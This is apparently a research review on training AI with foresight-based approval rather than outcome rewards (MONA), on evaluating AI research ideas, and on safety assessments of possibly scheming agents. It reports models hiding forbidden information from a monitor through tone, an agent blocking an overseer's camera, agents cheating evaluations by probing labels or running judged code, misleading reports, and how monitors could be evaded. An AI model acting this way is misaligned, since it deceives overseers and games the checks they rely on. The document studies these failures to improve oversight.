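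With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit without alerting the monitor, because it learned to convey nationality through its tone. It was supposed to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. It wrote that a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that the same figures left an English woman "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's accuracy fell sharply. MONA's model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

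The monitor contributed little to the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality at all.

Camera Dropbox allowed longer plans, of up to 50 moves. The team varied the *horizon*, the number of future moves whose rewards could affect the current one. The agent did not block the camera at a horizon of one, which is MONA, but it did at longer horizons. When the team added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, which brought it closer to the range where it blocked the camera. Even with large errors, the agent did the job well without tampering at some horizons. But the team could find those horizons because it knew the agent might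 block the camera, and a developer who didn't know what tampering to look for would have to guess the horizon.

In another run, the agent initially always blocked the camera, but it stopped after training with MONA. Good approval can therefore correct bad behavior as well as preserve good behavior.

Another environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to make them collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but didn't settle on any, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

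In every successful test, the researchers had built a flaw into the reward that a far-sighted agent could exploit. The results are good evidence that MONA blocks plans to exploit such flaws. They can't show how often real tasks contain these flaws, or how much useful planning MONA would block along with the harmful kind.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the data DeepMind had released and extended the experiment. In the released neural-network runs, the agent ended up exploiting the camera 91.5% of the time and doing the intended task 7.7% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath read these figures from the files rather than retraining the agents, so they confirm what DeepMind reported but are not an independent replication.

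The approval in those runs came from a calculation of the ideal behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced it with simple statistical models trained on examples. The best version never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. The low success rate may therefore be due more to the limited training than to the use of learned approval.

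Heath's overseer also had an advantage that real ones lack, because one of its models was trained on examples to recognise the camera trick. MONA is meant to prevent tricks that nobody has recognised. A harder test would train the overseer only on examples of good work and then run the agent for the full million steps.

### Approval and process supervision

Farquhar and colleagues trace this idea to *approval-directed agents*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes the action that it expects a particular person would rate highest after long thought. In chess, it would play the moves that this person considers good, even if it could see better ones. Christiano hoped that this would make mistakes mild. An agent with a careless overseer would mostly do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem.

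The ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. The agent would take a detour instead if the overseer rated driving onto a collapsing bridge far lower than taking a needless detour.

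MONA also builds on *process supervision*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which rewards the steps of a solution, such as each line of a calculation. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer. Process supervision can still encourage bad methods if training also carries the final reward back to earlier steps, because it then favours steps that both look good and lead to a high score, as the loan summaries did. Both language-model environments rewarded the first step, and models trained in the ordinary way still learned the tricks.

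Scores for individual steps can also reintroduce the outcome into the training signal. In another version of the loan experiment, the team scored each summary by whether a separate, fixed model made the rewarded decision after reading it. The summary writer received no later reward, but the hacking returned. The writer learned to use a tone that led the other model to infer the right nationality.

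Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the overseer could finish the task from there | Good plans score badly if the overseer couldn't carry them out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | The overseer misses merits and faults that are hard to foresee |
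| Asks a better predictor, such as a betting market | The predictor may foresee a high score but not mention that a trick causes it |
| Completes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent can steer whoever completes it |
| Has the agent complete the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any trick that works there |

The betting market matters for the forecasting methods in the previous section. A well-trained AI forecaster could predict results better than any human overseer. But if it is asked "What score will this summary earn?" and notices the coded nationality, it will correctly predict a high score. Someone would have to ask about the result people want instead, and would need a way to measure it.

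### The price of approval

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value its overseer doesn't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move. This limitation is hard to justify in Go, where winning is exactly what people want, but easier to accept where a surprising plan might be exploiting a flawed measure of success.

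In theory, the loss is limited. If the overseer accurately estimates how well an expert would do after each step, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. If the estimates instead assume the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best possible policy. Real overseers' estimates will not be accurate enough to meet either condition.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the programming environment, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A coding agent's misleading final report is also a single step, and the overseer will approve it if they believe it. Asking an agent to justify each step before the overseer scores it may help the overseer understand the plan, but it also lets the agent try to persuade them. Developers can limit these risks by making steps small enough to judge, though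 this takes more of the overseers' time.

Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that an agent lacks the corresponding aim. A Redwood Research post on whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives argues that training on immediate rewards may not determine whether a model also cares about distant ones. A model that did could behave the same in training as one that didn't, as long as the immediate and distant rewards didn't conflict, so training wouldn't penalize the distant concern.

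In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of the time. They thought that developers could still notice and fix most reward hacking, and that better monitoring should come first. But they worried that monitoring would stop working if developers also trained agents against the monitor. For instance, an agent rewarded for profit might discover ransomware, then learn to compress the malicious code so that a scanner missed it. With MONA, the agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to the overseer.

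### When to trust a prediction and when to wait

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments seem to support the opposite policy, because the chatbots gave better advice when the ratings came after a simulated purchase. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work but still consider foresight feedback safer for future, superhuman systems, if developers also use other methods, such as scalable oversight, to guard against single-step tricks.

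The disagreement arises partly because different people make the prediction. In the shopping experiments the customer made it, but an overseer with the full product specifications could have rejected the claim about 8K before anyone bought anything. A good MONA overseer would resemble the unaffected forecaster in Liang and colleagues' definition of hindsight value. The shopping results are evidence against asking for a prediction from the person the agent has just been trying to persuade.

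Each set of experiments also leaves out the other's main danger. The shopping chatbot could take no further action after the sale, so it couldn't interfere with the simulated outcome. In the MONA experiments, approval came from a calculation or from a fixed model checking narrow points, so the agents had little scope to talk an overseer into a bad plan. An informative comparison would use a task with both dangers, such as advising simulated students over a whole course, where the agent has some power to influence both the students' expectations at the start and the survey at the end.

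The two methods do conflict when an agent keeps acting until the rating arrives. Suppose an overseer has to choose between a plan worth 10 and a plan worth 6, and picks the better one 70% of the time, for an average of 8.8. Rewarding the outcome would select the better plan every time, unless training finds a third plan that tampers with the final rating and is really worth −20. If the overseer would have rejected that plan, rewarding the outcome is better on average only when training has less than a 4% chance of finding it. If the tampering plan were worth 5, the limit would be 24%. So the choice of method depends on how well overseers predict, how likely the agent is to influence the later rating, and how much harm that would do.

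If a chatbot recommends a television and only the customer can rate the recommendation, it is better to wait for the outcome, because the chatbot can't change how good the television turns out to be. The case for approval in advance is much stronger for an agent that manages a company's accounts for a year and also prepares the figures that determine its reward. Course advice falls between these cases. A chatbot that gives one recommendation can hardly affect how the student feels two years later, but a tutor that talks to the student every week could shape what she thinks a good course is.

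Developers can also use outcomes without rewarding the agent for them. They could improve overseers' predictions by showing them how other people's earlier plans turned out, or they could hold back the results and use them to check a finished agent, as the DeepMind team did with its separate programming tests. The check stays useful only while the results remain out of training. If developers repeatedly retrain the overseer on results that the agent itself produced, a plan that once tampered successfully will appear in the records as a success, and the overseer will learn to approve similar plans.

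## Research ideas whose worth appears after the work is done

An overseer who approves a research plan has to predict how the research will turn out. Two linked studies measured how well experts do this. In the first, reviewers rated written proposals. In the second, researchers carried out some of the proposals, and other reviewers rated the results.

### The same ideas before and after the work

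Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 natural language processing researchers. Each had ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as coding or factual accuracy. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted those it ranked highest. The team converted all the proposals to one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the program had written them.

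The reviewers rated the program's ideas as more novel than the researchers' (5.64 against 4.84) and about as good overall (4.85 against 4.68). Their overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement about an idea (0.85) but almost not at all with its feasibility (0.10). When the team split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed only 56% of the time on whether an idea was among the best or the worst, against 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at one AI conference agreed 72% of the time.

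In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the program. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. The table covers only these 43 ideas.

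| | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but there were so few projects that this lead could be due to chance. The evidence that scores for the AI ideas fell further is much stronger. Reviewers may be stricter with finished papers than with proposals, but that alone would have lowered both sets of scores by similar amounts.

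Many of the first reviewers had assumed that the method would work, while the second group could see weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Some AI proposals also included more than the researchers could deliver. One reviewer had been excited by a plan to have native speakers of several languages judge the outputs, but the researcher who carried out the project used a language model instead to save time and money. Human evaluations were replaced this way in six AI projects, though leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

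A model rewarded for the first set of ratings would have learned to write more proposals like the program's. Those ratings mostly predicted the later ones poorly, and AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. The program's selection method may have made this worse, because it picked the proposals that looked best before any work was done from a very large pool.

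Both studies covered only prompting methods, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The human ideas were not the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs on the spot.

### How long science takes to respond

A review of a short paper is still an early verdict. Science produces several later ones, each with its own delay and distortions.

| Signal | Usual wait | What distorts it |
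|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by a journal or conference | Months | Which reviewers the paper happens to get |
| Citations | Years | The size of the field, fashion, and the fame of the authors and journal |
| Replication | As long as another team needs, if one tries | Teams pick famous or doubtful results, and can make mistakes themselves |
| Practical use | Years or decades | Cost, marketing, and whether the field has practical uses yet |

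The NeurIPS conference tested its acceptance decisions in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Citations combine the judgements of many more people, but a paper can also be cited often because it is easy to criticise. Replication is a better test of whether a result is true, though a true result can still be unimportant. Replication also takes a lot of work. The 43 projects above took about 4,400 hours in total, even though they were small studies that needed no laboratory. Practical use may come closest to what the public wants from research, but number theory had few uses before cryptographers adopted it in the 1970s.

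Databases record the journals and citation counts of millions of papers, so trainers have mostly used those two signals. Like trainers of forecasting models, they use old cases whose outcomes are already known, so they don't have to wait for results. But a newly generated idea has no such record, so its reward has to come from a model's prediction.

### Training on citations and journals

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs from papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but one had at least eight, and at least 30%, fewer citations than the other. A model read both papers' titles and abstracts and earned a reward for picking the more cited paper.

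The team then tested this "Scientific Judge" on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The 30-billion-parameter version was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model gave it again with the papers in the opposite order, so random guessing would score well below 50%. However, the papers had been out for only about 7 to 19 months when the team counted their citations, so the test shows that the model can predict early citations but is weak evidence that it can predict influence over decades. The pairs were also fairly easy to judge, since one paper in each had at least twice as many citations as the other.

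Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge to train a "Scientific Thinker", which reads a highly cited paper and proposes follow-up research. The judge scored the proposals by comparing them in pairs, as in the fiction training. Three large language models then voted on whether the trained model or the original had proposed the idea with more potential. The trained model won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those used in training.

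Roughly two thirds of this gain came without any citation data. When the team used a judge that was not trained on citations, the win rates still reached 73.0% and 70.5%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Language models also made the final comparisons, and nobody carried out the ideas. Si and colleagues' studies give good reason to doubt such verdicts, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

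Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that Tong and colleagues compared papers with different goals, so the judge could rely on a popular topic or an impressive description of results. Their reward model reads a research goal and an idea for reaching it, with the results removed, and assigns the idea to one of five levels based on citations per year. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. The test papers came from the same years as the training papers, so this does not show that the model can predict the success of later work.

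Kale and colleagues then trained an idea generator on these predictions. They compared its ideas with published ideas for the same goals, giving more weight to comparisons with highly cited work. The share of ideas that a majority vote counted as high-impact rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. Training the generator only to imitate published ideas had lowered that share to 26.6%.

Journals provide an earlier signal than citations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers. They trained models to predict an article's tier from a short account of its question and theory. On articles published after June 2025, the best model in each field was right 55.0% to 85.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

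In management, the best model scored 59.2%, while a majority vote of journal editors and board members scored 41.6%. This does not show that the model judges research better, because it was trained on thousands of examples in this format, while the editors had to work without the methods and results they normally see, which the team had removed. The test also used the journal's tier as the correct answer, so a weak article in a top journal counted as excellent.

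### Scientific worth or popularity

Suppose one idea would help 500 researchers a little, and 4% of them would cite it, for 20 citations. Another would solve a serious problem for 20 researchers, and half of them would cite it, for 10 citations. A model that predicted both citation counts perfectly would still rank the first idea higher. Comparing papers within a subfield reduces this bias, but fashions within the subfield still affect citations.

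Tong and colleagues tested some of the obvious explanations by comparing papers by the same professor and papers on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge had learned more than which authors are famous or which broad topics are popular. It had also become better at predicting peer-review scores and online attention, which the team sees as evidence of general scientific taste. But the result for online attention fits the other explanation just as well, because a model that had learned what catches people's interest would improve on all three measures.

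A good predictor can still be a bad reward. The judge learned from abstracts that researchers wrote after they had their results, but the Thinker writes its abstracts before anyone has done the work. If strong claims go with high citation counts among real papers, the Thinker can earn a reward by making strong claims. This would be the causal form of Goodhart's law, and detecting it would require putting the Thinker's finished ideas through something like Si and colleagues' second study.

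Comparing AI proposals with later research has a similar weakness, because a good idea that everyone missed gets no credit. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did differ from human researchers. They chose similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers pursued.

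### Rewarding ideas that work

In some fields, trainers can base rewards on an experiment's result instead of its popularity. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model predicts which of two ideas will score higher on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, leading models of the time did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards to train models with 8 billion parameters to make the same kind of prediction.

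A program can also carry out the ideas. In experiments described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a language model proposed ways to train other models, and a program wrote and ran the code. In one of the two settings, the reward was the accuracy of the resulting model, or zero if the code failed. The average reward rose during training, but the best idea got no better. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same pattern and adds that the models settled on simple ideas and that their ideas became less varied.

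Training on average reward can favour simple ideas over ambitious ones. Ten simple ideas that each reach an accuracy of 0.6 have an average reward of 0.6. If nine ambitious ideas score 0 and a tenth reaches 0.9, the average is only 0.09, but a laboratory that needs one good method would prefer the second set. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related problem in programs that repeatedly edit and test code. These programs can end up making only the few kinds of edit that reliably improve the measured score, even when the system itself has not improved.

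The right response to this is not obvious. In one example from *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models read about such a system and chose the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the training objective, because the program already successfully ran over 90% of the ideas. The original researchers had instead improved the program so that it could handle more complex ideas. The test counts their choice as correct, but the record doesn't show how changing the objective would have turned out.

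### Agents on unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could handle a whole research project, including the choices that no program can score. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing power and web access. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers.

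The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most team members who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

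The problems began when the first experiments gave poor results. The agent working on tabular data dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and tried no new ones in the remaining 110 hours. It then argued that no method of this kind could work, which one of the researchers called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

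Each agent could also ask another copy of the model to review its paper. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the researchers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the project. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for research. But they had only bad papers to test the reviewer on, so they can't tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything.

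These agents did not hide their failures, unlike the coding agents that Greenblatt described. The team found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Poor judgement can therefore ruin a project even when the report is honest.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approaches. The agents had to submit something, so they could not report that they had found no answer. Some leaders of the project are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, although this agent used more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team has not yet tested newer models in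 this way.

### Improvement that a rejection can hide

These rejections may understate progress. Suppose a project succeeds only if a researcher makes ten independent decisions correctly. Someone who gets each one right 70% of the time will succeed on about 3% of projects. The success rate rises to 11% at 80% accuracy, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. An observer who saw only acceptances and rejections would barely notice the first improvement but would easily notice the later ones. Real decisions are not independent, and researchers can recover from mistakes, but the example shows why a record of failed projects is weak evidence that judgement has stopped improving.

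Smaller tests can measure individual research decisions. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive experiments to find out whether a research direction deserved more work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the proposals that were non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. This suggests that newer models have improved at an early step, though language models again judged the proposals. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with each new generation of models, and scoring each stage of a project separately, would show whether the later steps are improving too.

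Mathematics offers the strongest support for optimism. AlphaEvolve, a system from 2025, proposes programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. It has found more efficient ways to multiply matrices and better constructions for open mathematical problems. A computer can check such results immediately, as it can a formal proof, so both can provide verifiable rewards. (Whether skill learned this way carries over to work that nobody can check is a separate question.)

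Open problems are also already known to be important, because mathematicians have tried to solve them for years. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had good questions too, but no program could check whether they answered them well. If a model chose its own problems, a proof checker could confirm that its theorems were true but not that they were worth proving. To judge their worth, trainers would have to ask mathematicians or wait to see which theorems other people used.

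## Safety assessments of AI that cannot wait for the outcome

A company can't wait to see whether a new AI system is safe, because it may find out only when the system causes harm. It has to decide on other evidence, and AI agents now produce a growing share of it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on these agents could leave people confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to mislead them.

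Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which a company has each generation of AI agents work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, for the next generation. People and agents together produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates how likely the next agent is to be *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming, so it has no reason to sabotage the research. They study the case in which the researchers fail but believe they have succeeded, and leave aside failures that the researchers recognize.

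### How honest research could mislead

Nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers can test a model's maths ability with maths problems, but they can't safely give a powerful agent an opportunity to do serious harm to see whether it would take it. They rely on stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real agent.

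Judging whether an AI agent is safe to deploy is a hard-to-supervise task. Later results corrected physicists' belief in the aether, but they correct mistakes less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. A safety assessment has to be right the first time, because an overly optimistic one could lead a company to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone found the mistake.

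Training on human approval makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent's draft reports contain ten errors that reviewers would notice and two that they would miss, and training removes nine of the noticeable errors but neither of the others. The reports now contain three errors instead of twelve, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from a sixth to two thirds. A reviewer who finds only one small error may conclude that the rest is correct.

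Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being watched. They can also write more papers than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Today's models already oversell unfinished work, but reviewers can still catch many of these errors fairly easily.

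Human safety research has the same weaknesses, but the paper argues that automation will make them worse. It gives reasons for this but no measurements.

### Ten studies and one assumption

People can go wrong when they combine studies, even if each study is correct on its own terms. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how agents behave.

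Suppose ten studies test an agent that people initially think is as likely to be scheming as safe. Each study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the agent is safe and 30% of the time if it is scheming, so a reassuring result is three times as likely from a safe agent. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the odds that the agent is safe are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

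Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case a scheming agent passes each study as easily as a safe one. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A safe agent passes all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, only ten times as high, so the odds in favour of safety are about 10 to 1.

| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
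|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely lower the estimated chance of scheming. Adding one study that had the same error rates but did not rely on the assumption would lower it from 9.1% to 3.2%. If the assumption is false, the ten studies provide no evidence, and the chance of scheming is still 50%.

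Researchers can allow for a shared assumption they know about, for instance when two papers use the same technique. Other shared assumptions are harder to see, because agents with the same weights and training data may have the same blind spots, and their human reviewers may have them too. A company could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on the agent's choice.

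### Training on tasks that people can check

If approval is a poor guide on hard tasks, developers could train agents on easier ones and hope that the skill carries over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects this to work. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared it to the early history of language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of text, did not generalise well to other kinds, but GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, began to handle tasks it had not been trained for.

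Amodei thought reinforcement learning was following the same path, from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. He was "almost certain" that developers have a reliable way to reach tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, because he already saw models applying to them much of what they learned from tasks with checkable answers. He still had some fundamental doubt, but only about these unverifiable tasks.

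Bowkis and colleagues question the evidence for this optimism. Models write well, but people can judge writing, so the models' skill may owe more to direct human feedback than to practice at maths. They also raise a problem that would remain even if Amodei were right about ability. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions exactly. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will become good at predicting the results of bad tests. To find out whether the training had worked, the developers would have to judge the agent's own experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place.

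### Strong students with weak teachers

*Weak-to-strong* experiments study this problem in cases where researchers know the answers. A weak model plays the part of the human supervisors, and a stronger model plays the AI that they can't fully judge. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model without showing it the true labels. The student can become more accurate than its teacher if it already has some grasp of the task and doesn't copy the mistakes. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

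PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on true answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the same student trained on true answers 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

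The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see each score, so part of the 0.97 may come from picking lucky attempts. The agents also found ways to cheat. An agent could work out the true label by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a related task about code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had tried hard to make the tests resistant to cheating.

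The best method also worked on maths and code, while another leading method worked on maths but failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by half a point, which could be noise. The team suspects it did not draw out the model's knowledge well enough and doesn't regard the result as a basic limit.

To calculate a PGR, researchers need true answers, both to score the student and to measure how well it could have done. Nobody has true answers about whether a future agent is scheming. Developers who used a weak-to-strong method to judge this would have to assume that people's mistakes about scheming resemble a small model's mistakes about chatbot replies. If the people share a blind spot, the student may learn it from their labels, just as a reward model would.

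### Debate and decomposition

Scalable oversight aims to improve the judgement itself. In *decomposition*, people divide a question they can't answer into smaller ones they can, then combine the answers. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. If training rewards winning, each debater gains by exposing the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge has to settle only that step. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

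*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which might be right or wrong (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The researchers tested this second set-up because it resembles ordinary RLHF, in which a rater hears only one side.

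The gain from debate is encouraging, but guessing would have scored 50%. A weighted vote among several judges worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. After a debate about one fact, people's accuracy on a related fact rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An earlier study with older models, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found that people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The average drop was small, but when people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end.

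Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers would probably use AI judges for most debates. Results on AI judges conflict. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges role-playing particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the human judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may be due to chance.

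The debaters in both studies were ordinary models following instructions, not models trained to win debates. Such training would reward any winning tactic, including tricks that work on the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two early attempts at it from 2026. In one, debate training improved accuracy in maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

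Oversight also becomes harder as the gap in ability between the AI and its overseer grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. A good research agent would usually, but not always, be right, and the experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) show how hard it is to give useful help to people judging such an AI.

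### Combining uncertain parts

Debate suits conclusions that follow strictly from steps that are each true or false, and safety assessments contain few such steps. For example, assessors might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model is to the next agent. Experts may still disagree about this after dividing the question further, though Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

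The parts also depend on each other. In the example above, judges could hold ten separate debates and correctly conclude each time that the study was mildly reassuring. If they then multiplied the results, they would overstate the odds in favour of safety by a factor of nearly 6,000.

A debater could point out the shared assumption, but two copies of the same model may both overlook it. Even if one raised it, the judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption was to be false. An estimate of 10% leaves a 9.1% chance of scheming after ten reassuring studies, while an estimate of 1% leaves a chance of about 1%. Almost the whole assessment therefore depends on one fuzzy judgement, however carefully people check the studies.

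Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies, and its accuracy would be their score. People would have less to read and fewer results to combine, but an assumption made throughout the original research could survive in the condensed version.

### The case for a human-level researcher

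Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. While at OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that people need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it well. He says they will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field, and the model can then work out how to align a superintelligence for them.

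Leike also points to areas where researchers can now measure progress. Anthropic's best overall measure is an automated audit, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. The company's models improved greatly on it within six months in 2025, often after simple changes to their training. He calls the measure very imperfect and says alignment is still in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of its oversight research to them in 2025.

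In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *empirical* alignment research, which experiments can test, from *conceptual* alignment research, which people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. Science has a good record with empirical research, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it will be enough to build an automated researcher as good as the top human experts. Many copies of that researcher could then run experiments on oversight methods, which would help people judge conceptual work.

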